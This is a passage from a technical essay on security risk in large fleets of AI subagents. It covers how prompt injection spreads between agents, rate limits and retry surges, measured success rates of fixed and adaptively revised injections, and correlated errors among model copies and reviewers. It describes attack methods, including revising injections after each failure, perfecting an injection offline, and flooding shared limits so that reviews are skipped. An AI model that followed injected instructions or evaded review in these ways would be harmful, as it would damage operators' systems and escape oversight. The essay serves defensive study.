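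The star result understates the risk for AI agents because it uses the same β in both directions, whereas subagents are supposed to follow the orchestrator's instructions. Suppose a compromised subagent has a 1% chance of compromising the orchestrator, which then compromises every other subagent. One compromised subagent now leads to 11 compromised agents on average, because the compromise usually stays with that subagent but reaches all 1,001 agents 1% of the time. With p = 0.1% and per-agent scoping, the expected loss rises from 1 repository to about 11. The additional 10 grow roughly with the square of the fleet size, because doubling the fleet doubles both the chance that some subagent compromises the orchestrator and the number of subagents the orchestrator can then compromise. The link from subagent to orchestrator is therefore the natural place to check for injections.

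For networks of other shapes, *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that the threshold depends on the pattern of contacts only through one number, λ₁. This is the largest eigenvalue of a table with a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. If everyone has the same number of contacts, λ₁ is that number. Draief and colleagues prove that when β times λ₁ is below 1, a small initial infection reaches only a vanishing share of a large network. A star of 1,000 subagents has λ₁ of about 32 and meets this condition for β up to about 3.2%, whereas 1,000 agents that all contact one another meet it only up to 0.1%. The ring can exceed this limit without a large outbreak, so failing the condition does not prove that a layout is dangerous.

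An experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides a rough check of uniform mixing. It simulated groups of 30 personal assistants whose users exchange documents, and planted an attack that copies itself from document to document. Assistants compromised early each compromised 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. But 53% of all compromised assistants passed the attack to nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The number of compromised assistants rose roughly in a straight line, because an assistant could catch the attack only when its user asked it to read an infected document. Uniform mixing would predict accelerating growth at first. In 36 separate, smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants, group size had almost no correlation with the share compromised. These assistants belonged to different people and never communicated directly, so they mixed less than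 subagents on one job might. Still, the result suggests that an operator should check which subagents read each other's output before using fleet size as a stand-in for R.

That count has to include unintended channels. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments of agent benchmarks, in which the agents work on separate tasks and should not communicate. They started two containers (isolated environments for running programs) with the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, and one could read a message from the other over a common network. The same attempt failed in another framework, Harbor, which gave each session its own network. They also tested single handoffs, and four models carried out a harmful action in 40% to 95% of scenarios when it arrived as half-finished work. At those adoption rates, two or three handoffs per session would bring R above 1 if every recipient also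 passed the plan on. The test did not measure whether recipients did so, and Wu and colleagues warn that R has to come from observing a whole deployment.

All these models also hold N fixed. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of agents changes during a run when agents can start other agents. In these systems, a compromised subagent can create new agents that follow its instructions from the start, so the cap on the number of agents matters more than the initial number.

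### How rate limits work

Reach and spread determine how much a fleet could damage. A rate limit, which caps how often a client may perform some operation, affects how fast it can do so. One common method, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes for its own service, is the token bucket. The tokens in it are neither passwords nor pieces of text but permits to make a request. A full bucket holds L of them, and each request removes one. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request. New tokens arrive at a steady L per minute until the bucket is full again. (A service can also charge larger requests more tokens.)

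A limit of "60 per minute" can therefore allow more than 60 requests in a minute. A client that starts with a full bucket can make 60 requests at once and then one more each second, for a total of 120 in the first minute, as Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026) note when comparing methods in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*. A sliding window is stricter because it counts the requests accepted during the last 60 seconds and refuses any that would exceed the limit.

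For a fleet, the more important detail is which requests are counted together. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for how agents access tools, includes a simple limiter that keeps a separate count for each combination of key and network address. If 1,000 subagents share one key and one address, they share one allowance of L. If each has its own key, each gets its own allowance, and together they can make 1,000 × L requests without any of them exceeding its limit. Replacing a shared credential with separate ones is otherwise an improvement, but it can multiply the fleet's total allowance by N unless the service also enforces a shared limit.

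The same gap exists for limits on money or changes. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents whose individually permitted credits could together exceed a company-wide cap. A shared limit requires one component that monitors every agent's actions and keeps a common count. Anthropic's own service counts an organization's requests together against one limit, even if the separate limits for its workspaces add up to more.

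A limit also has to apply to the operation that does the harm. Limits on requests to the language model may slow a subagent's reasoning, but just one of its commands can delete a thousand files. To limit deletions, the operator has to count them at the code host or at another point that every subagent must pass through.

### Retry surges

A shared limit makes agents depend on one another even if they never communicate. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 11 coding agents shared one key for a model provider. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 text tokens each, although the service had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn. In later simulations with a limit of 50 requests per minute, every agent finished when there were five, but every agent failed when there were ten. The change was unusually abrupt because the simulated agents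 gave up at the first error they could not recover from, but it shows how a fleet can work well in a small trial and break down at twice the size.

Retrying failed requests can make an overload worse. Suppose 100 subagents each send a request to a service that has just stopped responding, and each retries up to five times. If every attempt fails, the service receives 600 requests instead of 100, at the moment when it can handle the fewest. Retries multiply if several layers of software make them. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers that each try three times, raising the load on the lowest layer by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. An agent fleet can easily have three layers: the network library repeats a request, the subagent repeats the tool call, and the orchestrator restarts the subagent. With six attempts at each layer, 100 subagents could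 generate 21,600 requests.

The standard defense is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure. In Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's simulator, the wait in seconds after a refusal is:

min(60, 2 · 2^j · (1 + 0.25u))

Here j is the number of earlier refusals in a row, and u is a number between 0 and 1 that varies between attempts. Without u, the waits would be 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. All 100 subagents would return together 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 seconds after the first failure, so the service would have more time to recover but would still face bursts of 100 requests. The variable part, called jitter, breaks up these bursts. It spreads the first retries over only half a second, but the fifth retries over up to 15 seconds. A wider random range would separate the subagents sooner.

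Backoff and jitter only spread the 600 requests over time, while a retry budget reduces their number. If the fleet may make only one retry for every ten first attempts, the total falls from 600 to 110, and most subagents learn quickly that the service is down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such budgets because a cap on each request's retries does not prevent a surge when many requests fail together. The software libraries for Amazon's cloud include a retry quota by default, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. But the Amazon Builders' Library describes this kind of control as local to the client, so 100 separately running subagents could each begin with a full quota.

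Retrying from one place avoids that problem. Agyemang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and the model provider, queues requests and retries the ones that fail. With it, one agent failed in a simulation of ten, and none failed in a simulation of 50. When the program only limited the number of simultaneous requests, 82% of agents still failed in a simulation of the original 11-agent run. Retries helped the most, which is compatible with Amazon's warning because a single coordinator made them and could hold back the rest of the traffic.

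Some retries do harm even when the service has spare capacity. If a subagent sends a payment and the reply gets lost, it cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it retries five times, it might pay six times. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across all attempts at one operation so the service can recognize repeats and carry out the operation only once. *OpenPort Protocol* tells clients to reuse the key whenever they retry a change. Without these keys, an overload that makes many replies time out can produce duplicate changes across the fleet.

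### What a rate limit leaves open

A rate limit slows harm without capping the total. Suppose every subagent in a fleet of 1,000 can delete all 1,000 repositories, and the code host limits the whole fleet to a burst of 10 deletions and then 10 more per minute. A compromised subagent could delete everything in 99 minutes if nobody intervened. If someone notices and revokes its access after 15 minutes, the loss is 160 repositories. With a shared limit, the worst case depends on how quickly people respond rather than on how many subagents an attacker controls.

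A limit of 10 per minute for each subagent would contain a single compromised subagent equally well. But if a poisoned page compromises 100 of them at once, their first bursts together are enough to delete all 1,000 repositories before anyone could react. Per-agent limits therefore protect against independent failures but do much less against failures that share a cause or spread between subagents.

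Capping the total requires a limit that does not reset during the run, such as 20 deletions per job, after which a person must approve more. Anthropic's monthly spending cap is one example, since requests stop until the next month or until the organization obtains a higher limit. Even a total cap cannot prevent a single irreversible act, because any limit above zero allows one request, and one request is enough to send a secret key to an attacker or erase an entire storage account. Only withholding the permission or requiring approval before the act can prevent this.

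A shared limit also lets one subagent, whether compromised or stuck in a loop, use up the allowance and leave the others waiting, which separate limits would prevent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a single heavy user can do this while total use stays within the limit. The agents left waiting may include those that review changes or watch for attacks. If the orchestrator continues when a review times out, an attacker could disable the review by generating traffic.

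An operator can prevent this by combining limits. If a fleet has a shared allowance of 100 requests per minute, the operator might reserve 20 for reviewing and recovery and cap each working subagent at 10 of the remaining 80. Eight runaway subagents could still stop the other workers, but not the reviewers. The reserved capacity could still run out when a large fleet produces more changes than the reviewers can check, so the orchestrator must also treat a missing review as a refusal.

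## Experiments on repeated exposure to prompt injection

The calculations so far have used an invented failure rate. Researchers have measured how often real models follow injections, but those rates apply to a fleet only if its subagents encounter injections in a similar way to the models tested. A thousand subagents might all read the same poisoned page, such as the release notes of a popular library, or they might read a thousand different pages, some of which carry injections of various kinds. An attacker might also see an injection fail on one subagent, revise it and try it on the next.

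The independent formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can fit the first two cases with a suitable p. No single p applies when an attacker keeps revising the injection, because each version has its own p.

### Many reads of the same page

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, built a web page with a hidden instruction and had a simple agent summarize it 50 times under each of several sets of protective instructions. With no protection, the agent followed one injection in 90% of runs and another in 98%. Warning it to expect attacks lowered both rates to 64%. Strictly defining its role stopped the first injection in every run, but the agent still followed the second in 36%. The most effective instructions combined prohibitions with a specific response step and lowered the rates to 4% and 0%.

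Even at a rate of 4%, if 100 subagents read the page independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one follows the injection. A test in which the injection fails in all 50 runs is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested whether repeated attempts are independent. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, texts to summarize that contained an instruction to make a harmless tool call. They tried six kinds of wording for the instruction and sampled two answers to each prompt. Without a protective instruction, the most effective wording worked half the time, another worked 21% of the time, and the other four each worked 4% of the time or never.

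The paper describes repeated attempts as close to independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24. This ratio divides the observed variation in results by the variation expected from independent attempts, so a value of 1 indicates independence. But with only two samples per prompt, 1.24 is a larger departure from independence than it appears. If the ratio has its usual meaning, it equals 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With N = 2, ρ is about 0.24.

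A correlation of that size matters more as the attempts accumulate. From the measured rates, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that an attacker who makes ten separate attempts with the best wording succeeds at least once 99.6% of the time. An attacker who sends one prompt ten times succeeds at least once 93.6% of the time. A fleet is very likely to have at least one failure in both cases, but the chance of having none is 16 times higher when the prompt stays the same (6.4% versus 0.4%).

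The test used one small model on one type of task, with 24 samples for each combination of wording and protection, and the researchers did not keep the raw log. For two of the wordings, only about half of the model's outputs were tool calls of any kind, so its low rate of obedience there may reflect confusion rather than resistance. The test does not show whether a larger model would answer the same prompt more consistently.

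### Different pages, each read once

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest set of injections from the real web. They took pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, kept the injections word for word, and rewrote the surrounding text to remove private information. Adding pages from an older benchmark brought the total to 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean copy for comparison.

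The researchers then had seven agents attempt each of 1,024 tasks on a page with its original injection. The injections achieved the attacker's goal on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. This first attempt resembles a fleet whose subagents each read a different page, except that every page here contained an injection.

An operator would have to multiply these rates by the share of pages that carry an injection. The benchmark doesn't measure that share, because the researchers started from pages that had already triggered a classifier or matched suspicious phrases. Suppose that 1 page in 1,000 carries an injection and that each of 1,000 subagents reads one page. At the 2.05% rate for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the seven agents, the chance of at least one successful injection per run is about 2%.

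The rate also depends on what counts as a success. The figures above count only attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues counted any movement toward the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call. On 19.74% of pages, Sonnet 5 followed the injection in this looser sense despite having recognized the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. The stricter measure is closer to the damage done, and the looser one to the number of subagents that stray from their task.

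Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in the classification test. A fleet could therefore use a separate call to the same model to screen pages before a subagent reads them, but false alarms would grow with the number of pages. Sonnet 5 flagged between 21% and 28% of clean pages, depending on the format it received them in, so a fleet that used it to screen 1,000 clean pages would get more than 200 false alarms.

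### An attacker who revises after each failure

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per task against each agent. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, one language model examined what the agent had done, and a second rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the task or the rest of the page. The researchers reset the test environment before every attempt. They stopped early if software confirmed that the agent's answer, or its changes to the environment, met the attacker's goal.

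The table compares the results with the formula's value for 64 independent attempts, each succeeding at the original injection's rate. All figures are shares of the 1,024 tasks.

| Agent | Original injection, one attempt | Independent formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
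| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula gives more than twice the measured rate for Sonnet 5 and less than half the measured rate for GPT-5.5. Small samples don't explain these errors. GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate is based on only five successes, but even with the top of that rate's 95% confidence range, the formula would give about 52%, which is still too low. For Sonnet 5, the bottom of the range would give about 58%, which is still too high.

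Differences between tasks can make the formula overestimate the success rate, as they did for repeated jailbreak attempts. In the extreme case, the original injection would always work on 21 of the 1,024 tasks and never on the others. The success rate would be 2.05% on the first attempt, as it was for Sonnet 5, and would still be 2.05% after 63 more attempts with the same injections.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested fixed injections, which were not revised between attempts, on 13 tasks. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and a defense that marks untrusted text. The best wording succeeded in 44% of attempts. From the rates for individual tasks, they calculated that an attacker would succeed on 60% of tasks within ten attempts, whereas applying the formula to the 44% average gives 99.7%. Their calculation also treats attempts on the same task as independent, so the gap is due entirely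 to differences between tasks. They may have overstated the gap, because each task had only 12 attack runs under each defense, divided among several wordings. A task on which injections rarely succeed could easily show no successes in so few runs, and the calculation would then treat it as safe for any number of attempts.

Revision, by contrast, raises the risk above what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the 64th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but by then the attacker has seen 63 failures. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 resisted the original injections about equally well, yet revised injections succeeded on 95% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 65% against GPT-5.5. A rate measured with fixed injections is therefore a poor guide even to which model will better resist revised ones.

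The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite show both effects. The attacker had succeeded on 4.00% of tasks after one attempt, 78.91% after eight and 93.55% after 64. Among tasks where the attacker had not yet succeeded, the success rate per attempt rose from 4% on the first attempt to an average of about 20% over the next seven, then dropped to about 2% over the remaining 56. Revision soon produced injections that worked on most tasks, and the remaining tasks were harder to attack. The formula's close match at 64 attempts is a coincidence, since it gives only 28% for eight attempts.

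Whether an attack succeeded depended in large part on the task rather than on the particular model. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of these it also succeeded against all six other agents. If successes against different agents had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded against all seven on about 127 tasks. Because the attacker searched separately for each agent and could find a different injection each time, the overlap shows that some tasks are easier to attack, but not that a single injection would work against all seven models.

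The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. For goals that required only a false or altered answer, it was 40.57% against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5. For goals that required a change to files, messages or other application state, it was 7.90% and 28.52%. These lower rates are more relevant to subagents that edit repositories. For the other five agents, the rates for such changes were much higher, between 59% and 91%.

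### Detectors and persistent attackers

A detector can look almost perfect against fixed injections. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined marked text with a detector, none of the 156 attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested a different detector against their revising attacker. This detector checked each page before Flash-Lite read it and blocked 94.53% of pages with original injections.

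| Attempts allowed | Tasks on which the attack succeeded, no detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

With the detector, an attacker needed about 17 attempts on average to succeed, compared with 10 without it, counting searches that never succeeded as 64 attempts. Nearly all the successful attacks used pages that the detector had let through. The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

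Finishing a task does not show that a subagent was safe. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed application state despite the detector, the agent also finished the user's task. An orchestrator that checks only whether the task was finished would have accepted the result in those 182 cases.

### From 64 attempts to a fleet

Subagents that read a page at the same moment all see the same version, so 64 simultaneous readings are not equivalent to 64 attempts at revision. A fleet that works through its jobs over several hours gives an attacker more opportunity to revise than one that reads everything within a minute. The attacker also has to learn why an attempt failed. In the experiment, the attacking software could inspect the agent's whole run, but the owner of a web page may learn only that somebody loaded it.

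But an attacker with access to the same model can run the search on a private copy and publish only a version that works. Every subagent that reads the page, including the first, then encounters the finished attack. The 64 attempts use some of the attacker's computing time, and none of the failed ones reach the fleet.

To estimate the damage, an operator would need to know how often the finished version works on a fresh run of the agent. Chen and colleagues stopped at the first success, so their results do not show this rate. If 1,000 subagents read the page, about 500 would follow a version that works on half of all runs, but only about 10 would follow one that works on 1% of runs and first succeeded by luck. Rerunning each successful injection 20 or 50 times would distinguish these cases.

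### Success by number of attempts in system cards

AI laboratories describe a new model and its safety tests in a system card, and some cards give the attack success rate by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

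These figures come from repeated attempts at the same target, not from a fleet of subagents reading different pages. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would push the cumulative rate past 78.6% by the eighth attempt, instead of the 200th. As with Sonnet 5, some attacks appear to succeed quickly while others hardly ever do. The contrast with coding also shows that the rate for a given model depends on the setting, so an operator whose subagents both edit code and use a browser can't apply one rate to both.

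Later models resisted prompt injection much better. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates near 0.1% for one attempt. These rose to 4.8% or 6.1% after 100 attempts, depending on whether the model used extended thinking. If the attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of exactly 0.1% would give 9.5% after 100 attempts, and 0.05% would give 4.9%. The rounded figure is therefore too coarse to show whether they were independent.

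Digital Applied (2026) lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. These rates could be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios, Claude Fable 5 was very hard to attack. If it is the share of attempts, and attempts are independent, at least one of the 200 would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

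In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of prompt injection. The adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++* did not include this model or OpenAI's strongest models, so its rates probably overstate the danger to a fleet that runs only the newest models. An operator who assigns subagents a cheaper model needs the rate for that model. The attacker in that test succeeded on 79% of tasks against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31% against the larger Sonnet 5.

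### Whether the agent reaches the injection

An injection can do harm only if the agent gets far enough to read it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied where in a job the injection appeared. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and attempted 20 tasks, such as looking up a week's meetings or summarizing a report, each with an expected sequence of three tools. Rashidi put the injection in the output of one tool at a time and counted a success when the agent used the attacker's address, file or other target in an action.

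The success rate was 60% when the injection came from the first tool and 0% when it came from the fourth. Most of the decline occurred because the agent had already finished. Rashidi estimated from the number of tool calls whether each agent had got as far as the injection:

| Position of the injection | Trials | Agent reached it | Agent followed it | Followed, as a share of those that reached it |
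|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 20 | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Agents that reached a later injection may also have been better at resisting it, but each row has at most seven cases, too few to tell. The fourth and fifth positions came after the end of every task, so an agent could reach them only by making extra calls. Longer tasks might produce successes at those positions.

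Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injection at any position. When the injection was in the first tool, however, it called no tools in 9 of 20 trials and so never read the injection. It resisted in the other 11. A fleet whose jobs require tool use could not avoid injections this way, so an operator should measure resistance only in trials where the agent read the injection.

Rashidi found that 12 of the 18 successes involved the first tool and suggested cleaning that tool's output as a low-overhead defense. Splitting a job among subagents can make this advice less useful. Suppose a single agent has ten pages available and finds its answer after reading three. If an orchestrator instead gives one page to each of ten subagents, they will read all ten, and each page will be the first thing a subagent reads. Exposures rise from three to ten, and cleaning first outputs means cleaning all ten pages.

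### From one agent to another

Repeated exposure can also come from inside the fleet, when a compromised agent passes harmful instructions or secrets to others. Qiao and colleagues tested a group chat of three agents running Llama 3 8B, with a fourth participant relaying a human's messages. One agent knew a secret and was told not to reveal it. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In the one case where the agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it.

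In further tests, the researchers sent malicious prompts to the whole group. Success rates ranged from 0% to 40%, and a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on the others, as one would expect from agents running the same model. But the researchers ran each test only three to five times, which was too few to estimate a correlation.

They also built a hierarchy in which a root agent delegated questions to subagents, one of which held a secret key. A single malicious request for the key failed in all five trials. When they repeated the request up to 15 times, three of five trials succeeded. Qiao and colleagues conclude that repetition can overcome an agent's instructions. But these results could have occurred even if repetition didn't make the agents more likely to comply with each request. If every request had a 6% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed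 about 60% of the time, and five single requests would all fail about 73% of the time.

These trials are too small to estimate R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn. An experiment to estimate R would need to start with one compromised subagent, record which others read its output, and count how many of those then acted on the attacker's instructions. It would also need to measure spread through the orchestrator separately.

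## Experiments on whether copies of a model err together

A subagent can misread a configuration file or overlook a bug even when no attacker has misled it. The damage depends partly on whether other subagents make the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often language models share mistakes, mostly by giving many models the same test.

### Two ways to measure shared error

The agreement rate when both models are wrong measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks at random among the three wrong ones, they agree a third of the time, so a rate of 33% is no evidence that their errors are related. With ten options, the rate expected by chance is 11%.

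The correlation of error records is the ρ of the earlier formulas, with a wrong answer counted as a failure, and its chance level is 0. Either measure can be at its maximum while the other is at chance. If two models fail on the same questions but pick their wrong answers at random, ρ is 1 and agreement is at the chance level. If they fail on unrelated questions but always choose the same wrong answer when both fail, ρ is 0 and agreement is 100%. An operator needs ρ to know how many subagents will fail together. Agreement matters when an orchestrator counts votes, because scattered wrong answers rarely form a majority.

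Random guessing is a lenient baseline for chance agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated a stricter baseline for each pair among 38 models, based on how often the other 36 gave matching wrong answers to the same questions.

### Different models, same wrong answers

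In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

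Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they shared neither. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Accurate models can agree more than less accurate ones and still fail together less often. Two models that each miss 5% of questions are both wrong on at most 5%, however closely they agree, while two that each miss 40% independently are both wrong on 16%. Accurate models may agree more because the few questions they still miss have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

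### Copies of one model

The prediction-market experiment by Begin and colleagues also compared copies with different models. It used four small models from different developers and questions with two options. With only one wrong option, two runs that are both wrong always agree, so ρ is the only useful measure. It averaged 0.679 between runs of the same model and 0.396 between runs of different models. By the effective-number formula, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

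Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right on 66% to 70% of questions, and a single agent was right on 70%. Making the model's word choice more random lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Giving ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to favor answers raters prefer. In one model family, this step raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The test questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have raised ρ because models learn the same misconceptions from similar text.

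### When copies read different inputs

All of these correlations come from models that answered the same questions. In the repository example, each subagent has its own repository, so a ρ of 0.68 doesn't apply directly.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that independent samples from one model are correlated because some questions are harder than others, the mechanism that Eckhardt and Lee described for separately written programs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation with rough numerical estimates from 15 models. After the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two copies had a correlation between −0.01 and +0.03, which means the copies had little or no further tendency to err together.

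Running the same model does not by itself make subagents' failures correlated if they read unrelated inputs, but the inputs in a fleet are usually related. A thousand repositories may depend on one library whose new version changes a default setting, and every subagent would then encounter the same change. Subagents may also share an ambiguous instruction from the orchestrator. If "clean up old branches" leads one copy to delete branches on the remote server, it may well lead others to do the same. An operator could estimate how much failures will cluster by grouping subagents by the inputs and instructions they share.

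Chance affects results more on agent tasks than on quiz questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents repeatedly on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, and reported how much of the variation in results came from differences between tasks. This share, which equals the correlation between two runs on the same task, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models. Ten copies given one task would therefore be equivalent to 2.7 independent agents at the lowest correlation and 1.3 at the highest. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reported that 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others.

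These experiments scored whether an agent got the right result, and none counted unauthorized actions. Copies of a model might be more likely to misuse permissions together than to make the same factual mistakes, because training gives them all the same habits about when to ask first. They might be less likely to if overstepping depends on a chance event such as a login error. Researchers could test this by giving many copies the same tempting situations and recording which ones overstep.

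### Programs written by copies

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. The experiment combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed an initial screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

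Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it, so the improvement is less general than it seems. About 32% of the possible trios still failed, averaging 416 failures each, mainly because two of their three members shared a fault, which a majority vote does not correct.

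Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. Average reliability, the share of problems on which every test passed, rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a vote among five.

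Votes among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the gain that voting would have produced if the same programs had failed independently, and votes among five from at least two models achieved 44%. Writing the programs in different languages helped less than using different models, and varying the prompt hardly helped. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs.

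Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures, which seems to contradict Kim's result, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had missed and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Nogueira and colleagues studied code and checked whether two programs failed the same tests, even if their outputs were entirely different.

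### Reviewers that run on the workers' model

A reviewer always sees the same input as the worker it checks, so different inputs offer no protection here. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. For each job x, b(x) is the chance that the worker introduces a flaw and t(x) is the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over jobs:

chance that a flaw escapes = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

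The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same jobs where the worker tends to make them. Suppose that one job in ten is hard. The worker introduces a flaw in 41% of hard jobs and 1% of easy ones, and the reviewer misses 80% of flaws in hard jobs and about 13% in easy ones. Averaged over all jobs, the worker's error rate is 5% and the reviewer's miss rate is 20%. If the two rates were unrelated, 1% of jobs would end with an undetected flaw. Here 3.4% do, so a fleet of 1,000 produces 34 undetected flawed changes instead of 10.

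A second reviewer with the same weaknesses would reduce the 34 to about 26. If the worker and both reviewers were unrelated, only 2 would remain. The number of undetected flaws grows in proportion to the size of the fleet in every case, but it grows faster when the worker and reviewers share weaknesses.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often a reviewer misses the worker's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. In the example, the reviewer misses 68% of the worker's own flaws and 20% of the others. Ghanem also suggests that models building, defending and testing software may fail together when they share training data or a common base, but treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles directly.

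*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two models as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft and returned a final program but could not run code.

| Writer | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

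Same-model review helped GPT-5.5 but not Opus. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, and Opus repaired 26 of them. Each reviewer repaired three of Opus's ten failed programs, but GPT-5.5 lowered the score of Opus's programs by breaking 13 that had worked, while Opus broke only three. In this small sample, how well the reviewer repaired failed programs and avoided breaking working ones mattered more than whether it was a different model. A reviewer that could only approve or reject would not have broken working code, though it might have rejected some.

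In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A weaker outside model did no better than the original. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment cannot show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. The raw outputs of the same-model reviews were missing from the records.

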